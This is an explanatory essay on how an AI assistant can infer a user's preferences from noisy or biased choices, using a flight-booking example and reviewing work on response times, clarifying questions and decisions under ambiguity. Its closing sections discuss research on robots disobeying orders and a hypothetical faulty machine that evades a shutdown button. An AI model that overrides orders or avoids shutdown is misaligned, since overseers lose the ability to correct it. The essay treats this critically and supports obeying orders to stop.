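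Hardly anyone would pay $1,000 a trip to avoid having status. If the assistant knew that status was worth between $0 and $50, the wrong discount factor would change the more expensive flight's advantage by at most 50 cents. Skalse and Abate recognise that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

They also proved that no continuous model can guarantee a small error in the reward if the person's behaviour may differ even slightly from what the model predicts. The problem arises near indifference. A user who orders the cheaper flight 51% of the time behaves almost identically to one who orders it 49% of the time, but they have opposite preferences. Fixing the overall size of the reward function doesn't help, because most of it may consist of amounts that cancel, as in the last row of the table. In some cases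 the theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance measure ignores the strength of preferences. Booking the wrong flight for someone who hardly cares does little harm, although her choices alone aren't enough to tell whether she hardly cares or is very erratic.

Hong and colleagues found, by contrast, that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect. Both findings are correct because they rest on different assumptions about what is unknown. In Hong and colleagues' grid worlds, the observer knew the whole reward function except for one number, so no large amounts could cancel. Their theorem also assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Skalse and Abate also criticise the use of ordinary distance between parameters to measure error, because two tiny but opposite rewards are close together by this measure,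 while a reward and its double can be far apart although they rank everything identically. Hong and colleagues had listed both the measure and the assumption of a single best fit as limitations.

A good approximate model of behaviour is useful to an assistant only alongside real knowledge of what the user might want. Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann or maximum entropy model keeps the error in the inferred reward within a given limit exactly when the person always behaves as the model would predict for some reward within that limit of her true one. The plain logit, for example, fails to keep the error within $4, because the habit makes a user whose hour is worth $20 look like one whose hour is worth $15.57. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes a condition of this kind and proves that the inferred reward then works about as well in new environments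 as the demonstrator's own behaviour would, apart from the usual sampling error. The condition is hard to check in practice because it refers to the true reward.

### When irrationality helps

A known bias can make preferences easier to infer, as it did with the optimist near the dangerous hole. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with many kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, because nobody can observe a real person's true reward function and compare it with the inferred one. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, an observer who knew the exact bias sometimes learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, and sometimes less. Every bias except loss aversion helped at some strength, given enough data.

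In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, whichever reward function they had, so their behaviour gave the observer less than 1% of the information needed to identify it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour gave the observer half of that information.

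Noise can help the assistant infer preferences. If a user sometimes errs and the assistant knows the link function, her choices reveal how strongly she prefers one flight to another, whereas error-free choices would reveal only which one she prefers. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases perfectly rational choices reveal nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann choices reveal everything about it.

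The benefit depends on having the right model. When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were often worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid world, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for her to see. A Boltzmann-rational person would have done so only if the nearby reward was almost as good, so the observer inferred that it was.

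Knowing the type of bias often helped a great deal, even when the observer was wrong about its strength. The airline example shows how this can happen. Suppose a traveller values status at $20 per trip because of the lounge, the more expensive flight costs $10 more, and she has no other reason to prefer either airline. When she books, she gives the next trip a weight of 0.3, although on reflection she would give it 0.9. With β at 0.1 per dollar, she books the more expensive flight 40% of the time.

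| Weight the assistant thinks she gives the next trip | Inferred value of the lounge | Flight it recommends, using a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $6.67 | Cheap |
| 0.4 | $15 | Dearer |
| 0.3 (correct) | $20 | Dearer |
| 0.2 | $30 | Dearer |

Any assumed weight below 0.54 leads to the right recommendation. But the assistant needs some reason to think she is short-sighted, because a far-sighted traveller who values the lounge at $6.67 would make the same bookings. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes the same general approach.

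Shah and colleagues found only a limited benefit from learning the bias instead of assuming Boltzmann rationality, which they attributed to their inaccurate neural planners. Chan and colleagues compared that assumption with a perfect model of the bias, so their figures are an upper bound on the gain from better modelling. They also scored the observer by the probability it gave to the true reward function, so it scored badly whenever it was confident of a wrong one. But a machine with a wrong reward function can still take the right route, at least until the environment changes.

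## Evidence that narrows the range of possible preferences

Besides watching its user order flights, an assistant with an imperfect model of her errors can time her decisions, see how she reacts when the rules change, watch her pursue a goal it already knows, or ask her questions. Each method can rule out preferences that would otherwise fit her choices, but it also requires a new assumption.

### How long she takes to choose

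People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Psychologists first found this in judgements with a right answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and researchers later found it in choices between risky options. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) used this regularity to infer preferences from noisy choices without knowing the noise distribution.

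Let D be how much better the faster flight seems to the user on a particular occasion, including the noise. She orders the faster flight when D is positive and the cheaper one when D is negative, and the further D is from zero, the sooner she orders. For each time t there is then some v such that she orders the faster flight within t seconds when D is at least v, and the cheaper one within t seconds when D is at most −v. The assistant doesn't need to know which v belongs to which t. Suppose it observes that, for every t,

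P(she orders the faster flight within t) ≥ P(she orders the cheaper flight within t).

Then P(D ≥ v) is at least as large as P(D ≤ −v) for every v. The average of D is the integral of P(D ≥ v) − P(D ≤ −v) over all positive v, so it can't be negative. If the noise averages zero, the faster flight is therefore at least as good for her as the cheaper one.

Here are two users who both order the faster flight 70% of the time when the cheaper one saves $10:

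| Time allowed | User 1 has ordered the faster flight | User 1 has ordered the cheaper flight | User 2 has ordered the faster flight | User 2 has ordered the cheaper flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20% | 5% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 seconds | 50% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| No limit | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |

If the same pattern holds at all other times, the first user's hour must be worth more than $10. The second user could have the strange noise described earlier, which averages zero but makes someone whose hour is worth $5 order the faster flight 70% of the time. Then the faster flight seems better by only $1 when she orders it, while the cheaper one seems better by $19 when she orders that, so she would hesitate over the faster flight and order the cheaper one at once. The assistant couldn't detect this noise from her choices alone, but her timing gives it a reason not to draw a conclusion.

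If the first user's orders at a $30 saving show the reverse pattern, her hour is worth less than $30. The assistant could infer the same range, $10 to $30, by assuming that the noise has a median of zero. It now needs only the assumption about speed and a mean of zero, which ruled out nothing on its own.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that the better option always meets the condition on timing if the noise is symmetric, as in the logit and probit. Someone who believes in the logit therefore loses nothing by using the condition. With asymmetric noise, the condition may not identify the better option. In one of their examples, a person chooses between a certain $1 and a 1-in-20 chance of $20, and her attitude to risk varies from day to day. She takes the gamble only 40% of the time, but its average utility is slightly higher because she likes it a lot on the days she prefers it. She chooses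 the certain dollar more often overall but the gamble more often among her fastest choices, so neither option meets the condition.

Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) report in *Time is Knowledge* that, in an existing data set of snack choices, the condition revealed a preference in just over 60% of the cases where people chose inconsistently. They also describe later work that used the condition to show that a sizable share of intransitive choices in experiments reflects intransitive preferences, which noise around a stable ranking could not explain.

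### Measuring strength by speed

If the noise is symmetric, response times also indicate how strong a preference is. Suppose the faster flight is better for the user. D then exceeds its true value on half of all occasions, and on those occasions she orders the faster flight sooner than she would if D equaled its true value. So the time she takes when D equals its true value is the time within which she orders the faster flight on half of all occasions, where the total includes occasions on which she orders the cheaper one. The shorter this time, the larger the true difference.

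Suppose she takes six seconds to reach that halfway point at a $10 saving, where she prefers the faster flight, and four seconds at a $30 saving, where she prefers the cheaper one. The flights are then closer in value at $10, so *h* − 10 is less than 30 − *h*, and her hour is worth less than $20. The earlier argument for this limit assumed that the noise had the same distribution in both situations, but here the noise may differ as long as the relation between value and speed is the same. If she also took exactly six seconds at a $24 saving, where she prefers the cheaper flight, then $10 and $24 would be equally far from *h*, and her hour would be worth $17.

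Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested this method on two sets of repeated choices between lotteries. For each person, they ranked the lotteries using only her choices against one reference lottery, then predicted her choices between the others. The method was right 76% of the time in one data set and 72% in the other, while none of four standard models exceeded 60%. They report that the 2021 paper's accuracy for the snacks was 80.7%.

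The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain comes from response times, because the standard models also restricted each person's attitude to risk to a one-parameter formula. When the researchers predicted choice frequencies instead, they had to assume that the noise had the same shape for every pair, and the advantage disappeared. Their average error in the first data set was 21 percentage points, compared with 14 for the best standard model and 33 to 38 for the others.

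The method needs many repetitions of the same choice, and anything else that affects speed distorts its results. If the cheaper flight is always at the top of the page, the user may order it faster for that reason alone. Benkert and colleagues suggest repeating the test with different allowances for this effect and accepting only conclusions that hold under all of them. They also adjust for each person's general speed by comparing her response time with the time she takes to answer a simple question, such as one about her marital status. For a typed command, the assistant would have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent writing.

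### Biased choices made at speed

Timing doesn't remove a systematic bias. If the user exaggerates the saving by *t* dollars to sound thrifty, her speed reflects the exaggerated figure, so the assistant learns about *h* − *t* rather than *h*.

An observer can infer a person's preferences better if it also sees her choose under an opposite bias of the same strength. Benkert and colleagues applied this idea to an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccination. When the default was no appointment, 34.2% chose to stay unvaccinated, compared with 30.3% when they already had an appointment. A third group saw no default and served as a benchmark, with 33.5% choosing to stay unvaccinated.

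They assumed that the two defaults sway an undecided person equally, and that accepting either one takes equally long. An undecided person would then accept either default after the same time, *t*\*. Everyone who truly prefers to stay unvaccinated accepts the no-vaccination default by *t*\*, and everyone who truly prefers vaccination accepts the vaccination default by then. So *t*\* is the time at which the shares of people who have accepted each default add up to 100%, and the share who have accepted the no-vaccination default by then estimates how many people truly prefer to stay unvaccinated.

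The estimate was 33.8%, closer to the benchmark than the simple average of 32.3% for the two defaults. Some of this accuracy must be luck, because with roughly 200 people in each group, the difference between the two defaults is smaller than its standard error. Across 5,000 redrawn samples, the method was the most accurate of three in 55%. To use this method on the user who wants to sound thrifty, the assistant would need to find people around whom she wants just as much to sound extravagant.

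Response times also address part of the dispute over happiness scales. Answers alone can't show whether extra income adds less happiness for richer people, because happiness among the rich might have a long upper tail. People in that tail should answer "happy" unusually quickly. Benkert and colleagues looked for this pattern among 3,743 survey respondents. They found the data consistent with extra income adding less happiness at higher incomes and rejected the opposite hypothesis. The test assumes that happiness affects response speed in the same way at every income.

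### Changed environments

In a sequence of choices, a quick decision shows that an action has a large long-run advantage, but not where the advantage comes from. The frequent traveller who books the more expensive flight 69% of the time may like the airline or want the lounge, and she could decide equally quickly in either case. A change in the rules can distinguish between the two explanations.

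In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved a general result of this kind. Suppose a person follows the soft Bellman equation with a known amount of noise, and an observer knows her behaviour in two environments with the same rewards but different transitions or discount factors. If the environments differ enough, only one reward function fits her behaviour in both, up to a constant added to every reward. Her behaviour in one environment is consistent with changing the rewards by any shaping function h. For the changed rewards to fit the second environment too, some shaping function there must change the rewards by the same amounts. The environments differ enough if this can happen only when at least one of the two functions is constant, so that it adds the same amount to every reward.

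For the traveller, write *d* for the immediate advantage of the dearer flight and *v* for the value of having status on a trip. With a discount factor of 0.9 and β at 0.1 per dollar, her 69% implies

*d* + 0.9*v* = 8.

Now the airline changes its scheme so that the dearer flight earns status only half the time, and she books it 48% of the time. That flight is now about $1 worse for her in the long run, so

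*d* + 0.45*v* = −1.

Subtracting gives *v* = 20 and *d* = −10, so she wants the lounge.

Some changes would not have helped tell the explanations apart. Suppose the more expensive flight had earned status 80% of the time and the cheaper one never, and the airline raised both chances by 20 percentage points. The difference between the flights would stay the same, and so would her bookings, whichever explanation is right.

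Suitable changes may also be rare. Rawat and Rust cite Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. Economists who wanted to predict the effect of lowering it had to estimate a model of preferences under the existing tax. When the rules do change, the observer has to assume that the rewards stayed the same. If fewer people earn status, for instance, the lounge may become quieter and more pleasant.

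The theorem also assumes that the observer knows how the person plans. If the assistant doesn't know the weight *w* that the traveller gives to her next trip, it can learn only that *wv* = 18 from the two schemes. She may value status at $20 and give the next trip a weight of 0.9, or value it at $60 and give it a weight of 0.3. A third scheme, in which status arrives two trips later instead of one, would distinguish these cases, because she would book the more expensive flight 65% of the time in the first and 39% in the second. But this works only if she discounts each further trip by the same factor. Observing her in new environments can test a planner of a known form but can't establish which form is correct. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, she could still be someone who hates the lounge and plans perversely in every environment.

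### Tasks with known rewards

The assistant can learn how its user errs by watching her pursue a goal it already knows. Suppose her employer tells her to value an hour at $20 on business trips, and she orders the cheaper flight 30% of the time when it saves $10 and takes an hour longer. On her own trips, she orders it equally often when it saves $4 for the same extra hour. If she makes the same errors on both kinds of trip and the link function is strictly increasing, the cheaper flight has the same net value to her in both cases. If *h* is the dollar value of an hour of her own time, then 10 − 20 = 4 − *h*, so her hour is worth $14. The assistant doesn't need to know the link function, and any constant bias towards one flight cancels out.

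The calibration works only if her errors are the same on business trips and on her own trips. Suppose that on business trips she says "cheaper" out of habit in 20% of her orders and otherwise follows a logit rule, as in the earlier example, but has no such habit on her own trips. Her hour is then worth about $8.35, and the calibration has made the estimate less accurate than it looks.

*Supervised Reward Inference* applies calibration without modelling the person's planning. Its training data consist of many tasks, each with recorded behaviour and a sample of situations labelled with their true rewards. One neural network condenses the behaviour into a short numerical summary of the task, and a second uses the summary to predict the reward in any situation. The behaviour could be a gesture that shows what the person wants rather than an attempt to do the task well. Researchers can also label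 situations the person never visited, choosing them to cover whatever a machine might encounter later.

The method scored close to the best possible on Shah and colleagues' benchmark of biased simulated people, and it also did well on simulated robot tasks. With enough data, it is provably the best method on average if new tasks and behaviour come from the same distribution as the training data.

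That condition applies to rewards as well as to the person's errors. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average reward among the training tasks that produced similar behaviour. If every employer in the training data valued an hour at between $15 and $25, the ideal network would never infer a value outside that range, however the user behaved on her own trips. Shah and colleagues' method of learning the planner from known tasks requires only the errors to carry over, but the analyst must then infer the rewards from behaviour, starting from an assumption about which rewards are plausible.

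Transfer is most credible when the known and unknown tasks feel alike to the person, with the same screen and time pressure and similar stakes. She must also pursue the assigned reward. An employee may be less careful with her employer's money than with her own, or may choose the flight that suits her and ignore the $20. An assistant could compare business trips for different employers to see whether her errors vary with the task. But it can't run that comparison on her own trips, because it doesn't yet know her reward there. Someone who plans sensibly for her employer and perversely for herself would produce the same data as someone who plans sensibly throughout and has the opposite preferences on her own trips.

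### Choosing what to ask

An assistant that only watches its user sees just the situations that arise, but one that asks questions can choose the situations, which removes the ambiguity that comes from having too few of them. If it knows that she values an hour at between $10 and $30, it can ask whether she would take a flight that is an hour longer to save $20. If it suspects a constant bias in her choices, it can ask about flights with different travel times.

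Her answers are noisy choices too. Suppose her hour is worth $16 and she answers by the logit formula with β at 0.1 per dollar. She would then pick the cheaper flight 60% of the time when it saves $20. An assistant that assumes only that the noise has a median of zero would need about 100 answers to learn that her hour is worth less than $20, because that is how many it takes for the gap between 60% and 50% to reach two standard errors. The questions that would narrow the range most are often those where she is close to indifferent, and her answers to these are the least reliable. The 100 answers also wouldn't be independent, since she would remember what she said.

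Asking about the right things therefore helps. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that learns from demonstrations by someone who can't attend to everything at once. While showing the robot how to carry coffee, she might keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a person. A standard method would ignore her limited attention and infer that she hardly cares about keeping the cup away from the person.

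The robot first sorts the task's features into those the person demonstrated well, those she neglected and those that don't matter. It uses an earlier method to detect neglect and a language model to assess relevance. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have a weight near zero. It then shows her pairs of movements and asks which she prefers, choosing the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Its questions are mostly about the neglected features, because most of its remaining uncertainty is about them. It can also tell her which feature to focus on.

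In simulations, the robot's behaviour scored on average 13% higher than with the standard method after five questions, and 11% higher after ten. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected starting beliefs and the explanations significantly improved the reward that the robot learned from ten questions, and they worked better together. But the researchers told participants what to want, and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, where the robot had to detect neglect itself, it sometimes discarded good information.

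Telling people which feature to focus on adds the assumption that they disregard the others. Merker and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula but give each feature its own rationality parameter, which they set to zero for every feature the person was told to disregard. If the person weighs those features anyway, the robot attributes their influence to the wrong feature. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another reported liking to balance them.

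When the simulated people complied perfectly and considered only the neglected features, the robot learned quickly at first. With one neglected feature, however, its performance then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the rest. Similarly, a user who compares two flights on travel time alone would confirm that she prefers the shorter one, but would not reveal how much she values an hour of her time. To learn that, the assistant has to ask her to weigh time against money.

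### Clarifying questions

Assistants built on language models can ask about a command directly. Suppose a user asks for "the cheapest" flight, and the assistant, allowing for what she could have said instead, puts the chance that she would mind a much slower one at 25%. It asks, "Would a much slower flight be all right?" She says yes. How much this changes the assistant's belief depends on how people answer such questions:

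| Users who would mind, but say yes | Users who wouldn't mind and say yes | Chance that this user would mind |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 3% |
| 40% | 95% | 12% |

Users might say yes too readily because they want to be agreeable or to finish the booking quickly. Asking again would not correct this, because the same reasons would still apply. The question has removed most of the doubt about why the user left out the caveat, but the assistant now needs a model of her answers as well as her commands.

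It also has to ask at the right times, which the language models tested by Bila and colleagues often failed to do. Every instruction in those tests had a correct answer, so the tests measured whether models can find out what a speaker meant, not whether they can discover a preference she has never had to put into words.

By asking a question, the assistant can also alert the user to an option she didn't know she had, such as rebooking when fares fall. But it can ask only about possibilities it has thought of. Merker and colleagues' robot likewise starts from a given list of features and can't discover that the person cares about something else. An open question, such as "Is there anything else I should know?", avoids that limit, but the user then has to think of the answer herself and decide whether it is worth saying.

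## How to act when several preferences fit the commands

An assistant that can't work out exactly what its user wants still has to book something, preferably without questioning her every time. Sometimes the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. In the flight example, the median restriction puts the value of an hour between $10 and $30. If tomorrow's cheaper flight takes an hour longer and saves $8, the faster flight is better at every value in that range. If it saves $35, the cheaper flight is always better. Similarly, the methods that Kallus developed for language models find the best policy without identifying the reward or the link.

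An action dominates another if it is at least as good in every case that remains possible and better in some. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, uses "ambiguity" for decisions in which no action dominates all the others. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) contrasts ambiguity with ordinary uncertainty, where enough data would point-identify the answer.

### A saving of $18

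Suppose the cheaper flight saves $18 and takes an hour longer, and the user has told the assistant to book whichever is better for her. The cheaper flight is better if her hour is worth less than $18. The table shows the regret from each booking at the two ends of the range.

| Booking | Regret if an hour is worth $10 | Regret if an hour is worth $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper flight | $0 | $12 |
| Faster flight | $8 | $0 |

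Manski compares three criteria for such decisions. The function w(c,s) gives the welfare from action *c* in state *s*, which here is the value of the hour.

- Bayesian averaging picks the action with the highest average w(c,s), using subjective probabilities for the states.
- Maximin picks the action with the highest minimum of w(c,s) over all states.
- Minimax regret picks the action with the lowest maximum regret, where regret is the best available welfare in state *s* minus w(c,s).

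Each criterion amounts to acting as if the hour had one particular value, but that value depends on how the assistant sets up the problem:

| Rule | Acts as if an hour were worth | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the logit estimate | $15.57 | Cheaper |
| Minimax regret, in dollars | $20 | Faster |
| Minimax regret, in minutes | $15 | Cheaper |
| Maximin, counting travel time as a cost | $30 | Faster |
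| Maximin, counting free time as a benefit | $10 | Cheaper |
| Bayesian, every value from $10 to $30 an hour equally likely | $20 | Faster |
| Bayesian, every value from 2 to 6 minutes a dollar equally likely | $16.48 | Cheaper |

Minimax regret in dollars selects the faster flight, because that choice could lose at most $8, while the cheaper flight could lose $12. The rule selects the cheaper flight only when the saving exceeds the midpoint of the range. Trusting the logit estimate risks the $12 loss. Manski calls this approach, which treats an estimate as the truth, "as-if optimization".

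The flight that minimax regret selects depends on whether regret is measured in dollars or minutes. At $30 an hour, a dollar is worth two minutes to the user, so the $12 loss is 24 minutes. At $10 an hour, a dollar is worth six minutes, so the $8 loss is 48 minutes, and the cheaper flight has the smaller maximum regret when measured in minutes. To choose a unit, the assistant has to decide which matters equally to her in all the cases it is considering, a dollar or an hour. It can't learn this from her choices, because they don't show how strongly she prefers one option to another.

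Maximin also depends on the zero point. If the assistant counts travel time as a loss, both flights are worst for her when her hour is worth $30, so the faster one is better. If it instead counts the hours she has left in the day as a benefit, both are worst when her hour is worth $10, so the cheaper one is better. The two accounts differ by the same amount for both flights, so they predict the same commands. Regret doesn't have this problem, because the amount cancels.

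Choosing at random can sometimes lower the maximum expected regret. If the assistant books the cheaper flight with probability 0.4, its expected regret is at most $4.80, since 0.4 × 12 and 0.6 × 8 are both 4.8. That is less than half of the worst possible regret, and no policy can guarantee such a low level when every reward function is possible. A user might object to a random choice for a single trip, but over many similar trips, booking the cheaper flight 40% of the time limits her average loss in the same way.

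So far, we have assumed that the assistant knows the exact choice probabilities. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies decisions based on noisy estimates and shows that, in a general class of such problems, a maximin decision-maker can do no better than ignore the data. The flight example suggests why. Suppose the assistant initially thinks an hour could be worth up to $100, and counts travel time as a cost. A finite record of orders can make $100 very unlikely but can't exclude it, so a maximin assistant always prepares for that case and books the faster flight.

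Minimax regret does use the data. But Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the identified set is wide enough, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, all of which sometimes randomise. They identify the one that randomises least often. Yata's *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) derives an exact minimax-regret rule for choosing between two policies with a finite sample, and applies it to the eligibility cutoff of a school construction programme in Burkina Faso.

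### What the prior contributes

For each possible value of the hour, a Bayesian assistant multiplies that value's prior probability by the probability, given that value, of a link that produces the observed 30% and 90%. Both probabilities come from its beliefs before it saw any orders. If it considers suitable links equally likely at every value between $10 and $30, no number of orders will change the relative probability of any two values in that range, such as $11 and $29.

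Spreading the probability evenly doesn't avoid the problem, as the last two rows of the table show. Both priors cover the same range and seem to express ignorance, but they lead to different bookings because one spreads probability evenly over dollars per hour and the other over minutes per dollar.

A prior can also contain real knowledge. If most similar travellers value an hour at about $15 and few at more than $25, the cheaper flight is probably the better choice. Minimax regret doesn't use this information because it depends only on the ends of the range. If weaker assumptions raised the upper end to $50, an assistant using minimax regret would act as if an hour were worth $30, even if hardly anyone values an hour that highly. Averaging is therefore better when evidence supports the prior. Without that evidence, minimax regret is easier to defend. If several credible priors favour the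 same flight, the assistant doesn't have to choose among those priors.

In either case, the assistant should store more than one estimate, since it can't calculate these regrets from $15.57 alone. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, similarly argues for training prediction systems to give accurate probabilities, and considering how bad different errors are only when making a decision. Gans proves that, under a condition on how training rewards information, this is at least as good for every later decision as considering the errors during training. The advantage can disappear if people find the probabilities too hard to use.

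### Nearby noise distributions

The range of $10 to $30 allows some very strange noise, while the logit estimate allows only one shape. Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, developed a method for the cases in between. The analyst starts with an assumed noise distribution F\*, such as the one behind the logit, and considers every distribution F within a distance δ of it. The lowest value of the quantity of interest is then

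min over θ and F of E_F[k(U, θ)],

subject to two conditions: θ and F together reproduce the observed choice probabilities, and D(F‖F\*) ≤ δ.

Here θ contains the preference parameters, U is the noise, k gives the quantity of interest, and D is a measure of divergence such as KL. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest value. The search is over all distributions, but for a given θ the solution only reweights F\*, and the weights depend on a few numbers, roughly one for each condition. Solving a convex problem gives these numbers, and the size of the problem doesn't grow with δ. As δ increases, the bounds approach those that hold without any assumption about the shape of the noise.

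In the flight example, suppose the median of the noise is zero and F\* is a logistic distribution with any spread. If the KL divergence from F\* is at most 0.01, an hour is worth between about $14.27 and $17.00, so the cheaper flight is still the right choice when it saves $18. The recommendation can change once the divergence reaches 0.028, where the link differs from a logit by at most about six percentage points. Someone observing the noise directly would need roughly 70 draws to notice that difference. The logit's recommendation therefore depends on a fairly precise belief about the noise.

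In their working paper, Christensen and Connault (2021) applied the method to two published studies. The first, by Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss, estimated how much women in the United States gain in the marriage market from completing college instead of leaving with "some college". With the usual logit noise, this premium rose from negative for white women born in the early 1940s to positive for those born in the late 1960s. At δ = 0.01, where the noise looks almost identical to logit noise, the bounds for every birth year included both positive and negative premiums. The bounds were wide mainly because a small change in the noise allowed large changes in the estimated preferences. Requiring the noise to treat different types of spouse symmetrically shrank the bounds by about two thirds, and the rise in the premium then held at δ = 0.01.

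The second application was Rust's model of bus engine replacement. With logit noise, cutting maintenance costs by 10% raises the operator's average welfare by about 73 units. If the noise distribution can diverge from logit by up to δ = 0.01, the gain could be anywhere from 44.6 to 105.4. Paying 40 units for the reduction would be worthwhile under all these distributions, but whether it would be worth 80 units depends on the noise. Christensen and Connault report in a supplement that other measures of divergence lead to the same conclusions in both applications.

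No value of δ is correct in itself, so an analyst has to judge which distributions are plausible. Plotting the distribution that produces each bound helps. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and bounds predictions about sequences of choices when the rewards are not identified. The two methods can be used together.

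### Obeying orders or serving preferences

The user may also give an order that conflicts with what the assistant has inferred about her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that infers the person's reward function from her orders and then does what seems best for her. In the paper's example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

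In Milli and colleagues' main model, a person gives an order in each of many unrelated situations, and her reward is a weighted sum of known features. She chooses her orders according to the Boltzmann formula, and the robot knows this. The best robot acts on the average of its beliefs about the weights. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot never does worse in expectation than an obedient one, and that it always obeys only if the person never errs. As it learns, it ends up following her orders only when they are optimal. It eventually gains more from disobeying people who err more often, but it also learns more slowly from them.

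The proof treats the noise in the user's orders as error. Suppose her hour is worth $16, β is 0.1 per dollar, and the cheaper flight saves $30 but takes an hour longer. She then orders the faster flight 20% of the time. If these orders are slips, each costs her $14, and an assistant that always booked the cheaper flight would make her $2.77 better off per trip. But if they reflect reasons the assistant can't see, as in McFadden's interpretation, she is right every time, and always booking the cheaper flight would make her $2.20 worse off per trip. Her orders have the same probabilities in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from past orders whether to obey.

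Milli and colleagues also examine what happens when the robot's model is wrong. A wrong β is again harmless for a robot that uses maximum likelihood. The Bayesian robot would be the best one if its model were correct, but a wrong β can mislead it, because β determines how much weight it gives the orders relative to the prior.

Leaving out a feature the person cares about is more serious than including an irrelevant one. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed robots that always obeyed. For example, an assistant that considers only fares and travel times can't explain a traveler's order for a slower, more expensive flight. It would treat the order as a mistake, when the traveler may prefer that airport.

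A robot can also use a person's orders to check whether its model is good. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders and count how many it would have followed if it had estimated the person's preference weights from that order alone. With a good model, it should follow nearly all of them. If it would have followed fewer, it obeys every order from then on. This robot did better than the standard one when its model was missing features, and equally well when no features were missing. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

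A flight assistant could question an order only when every preference in the identified set makes it a mistake. Suppose every preference in the set values an hour at $30 or less, and the user orders a flight that is an hour faster but $35 more expensive. Under each of these preferences, the order leaves her at least $5 worse off. But she may have a meeting, so checking with her is still safer than overriding the order.

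*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases where even a perfectly rational person's actions leave her goal unclear, because every action that is best for that goal is also best for another. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that a user prefers the faster of two flights or is indifferent, and that an indifferent user picks at random. After she orders the faster flight once, there is still a one in three chance that she is indifferent, even if she is perfectly rational.

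### Orders to stop

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that inferring preferences is not a safe basis for obeying an order to shut down. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a machine both pursue the person's reward, which only she knows. Earlier work had shown that a machine unsure of this reward has a reason to accept being switched off, because the order is evidence about what she wants. Researchers call a machine that accepts such correction "corrigible". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible machine to an employee crafty enough to prevent any attempt to fire them.

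Carey's counterexample is a machine that may have a programming error. It can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person giving it orders knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the machine value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty machine always takes the risky action, whatever she orders and however much it learns about her. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever she orders.

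Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working machine earns 1 before the shutdown order matters, and a faulty one stops before doing harm, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the button works. Rewarding the machine for shutting down may make working machines shut down too. Compensating it for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the button leaves it worse off. If avoiding the button benefits it even slightly, the faulty machine will do so.

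Carey also shows that the test proposed by Milli and colleagues can miss an error. If the machine records a good action and a bad one as the same action, it predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then takes the bad action every time. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system and that the system has no incentive to disable.

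These examples show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. They also involve a different kind of order from most that Milli and colleagues consider. Wrongly obeying "take the faster flight" costs a few dollars, and wrongly obeying "stop" usually causes a delay. Ignoring a justified order to stop can do far more harm, and the assistant is most likely to ignore one when its model of the user is wrong. The case for obeying orders to stop therefore doesn't depend on how well the assistant can infer the user's preferences.
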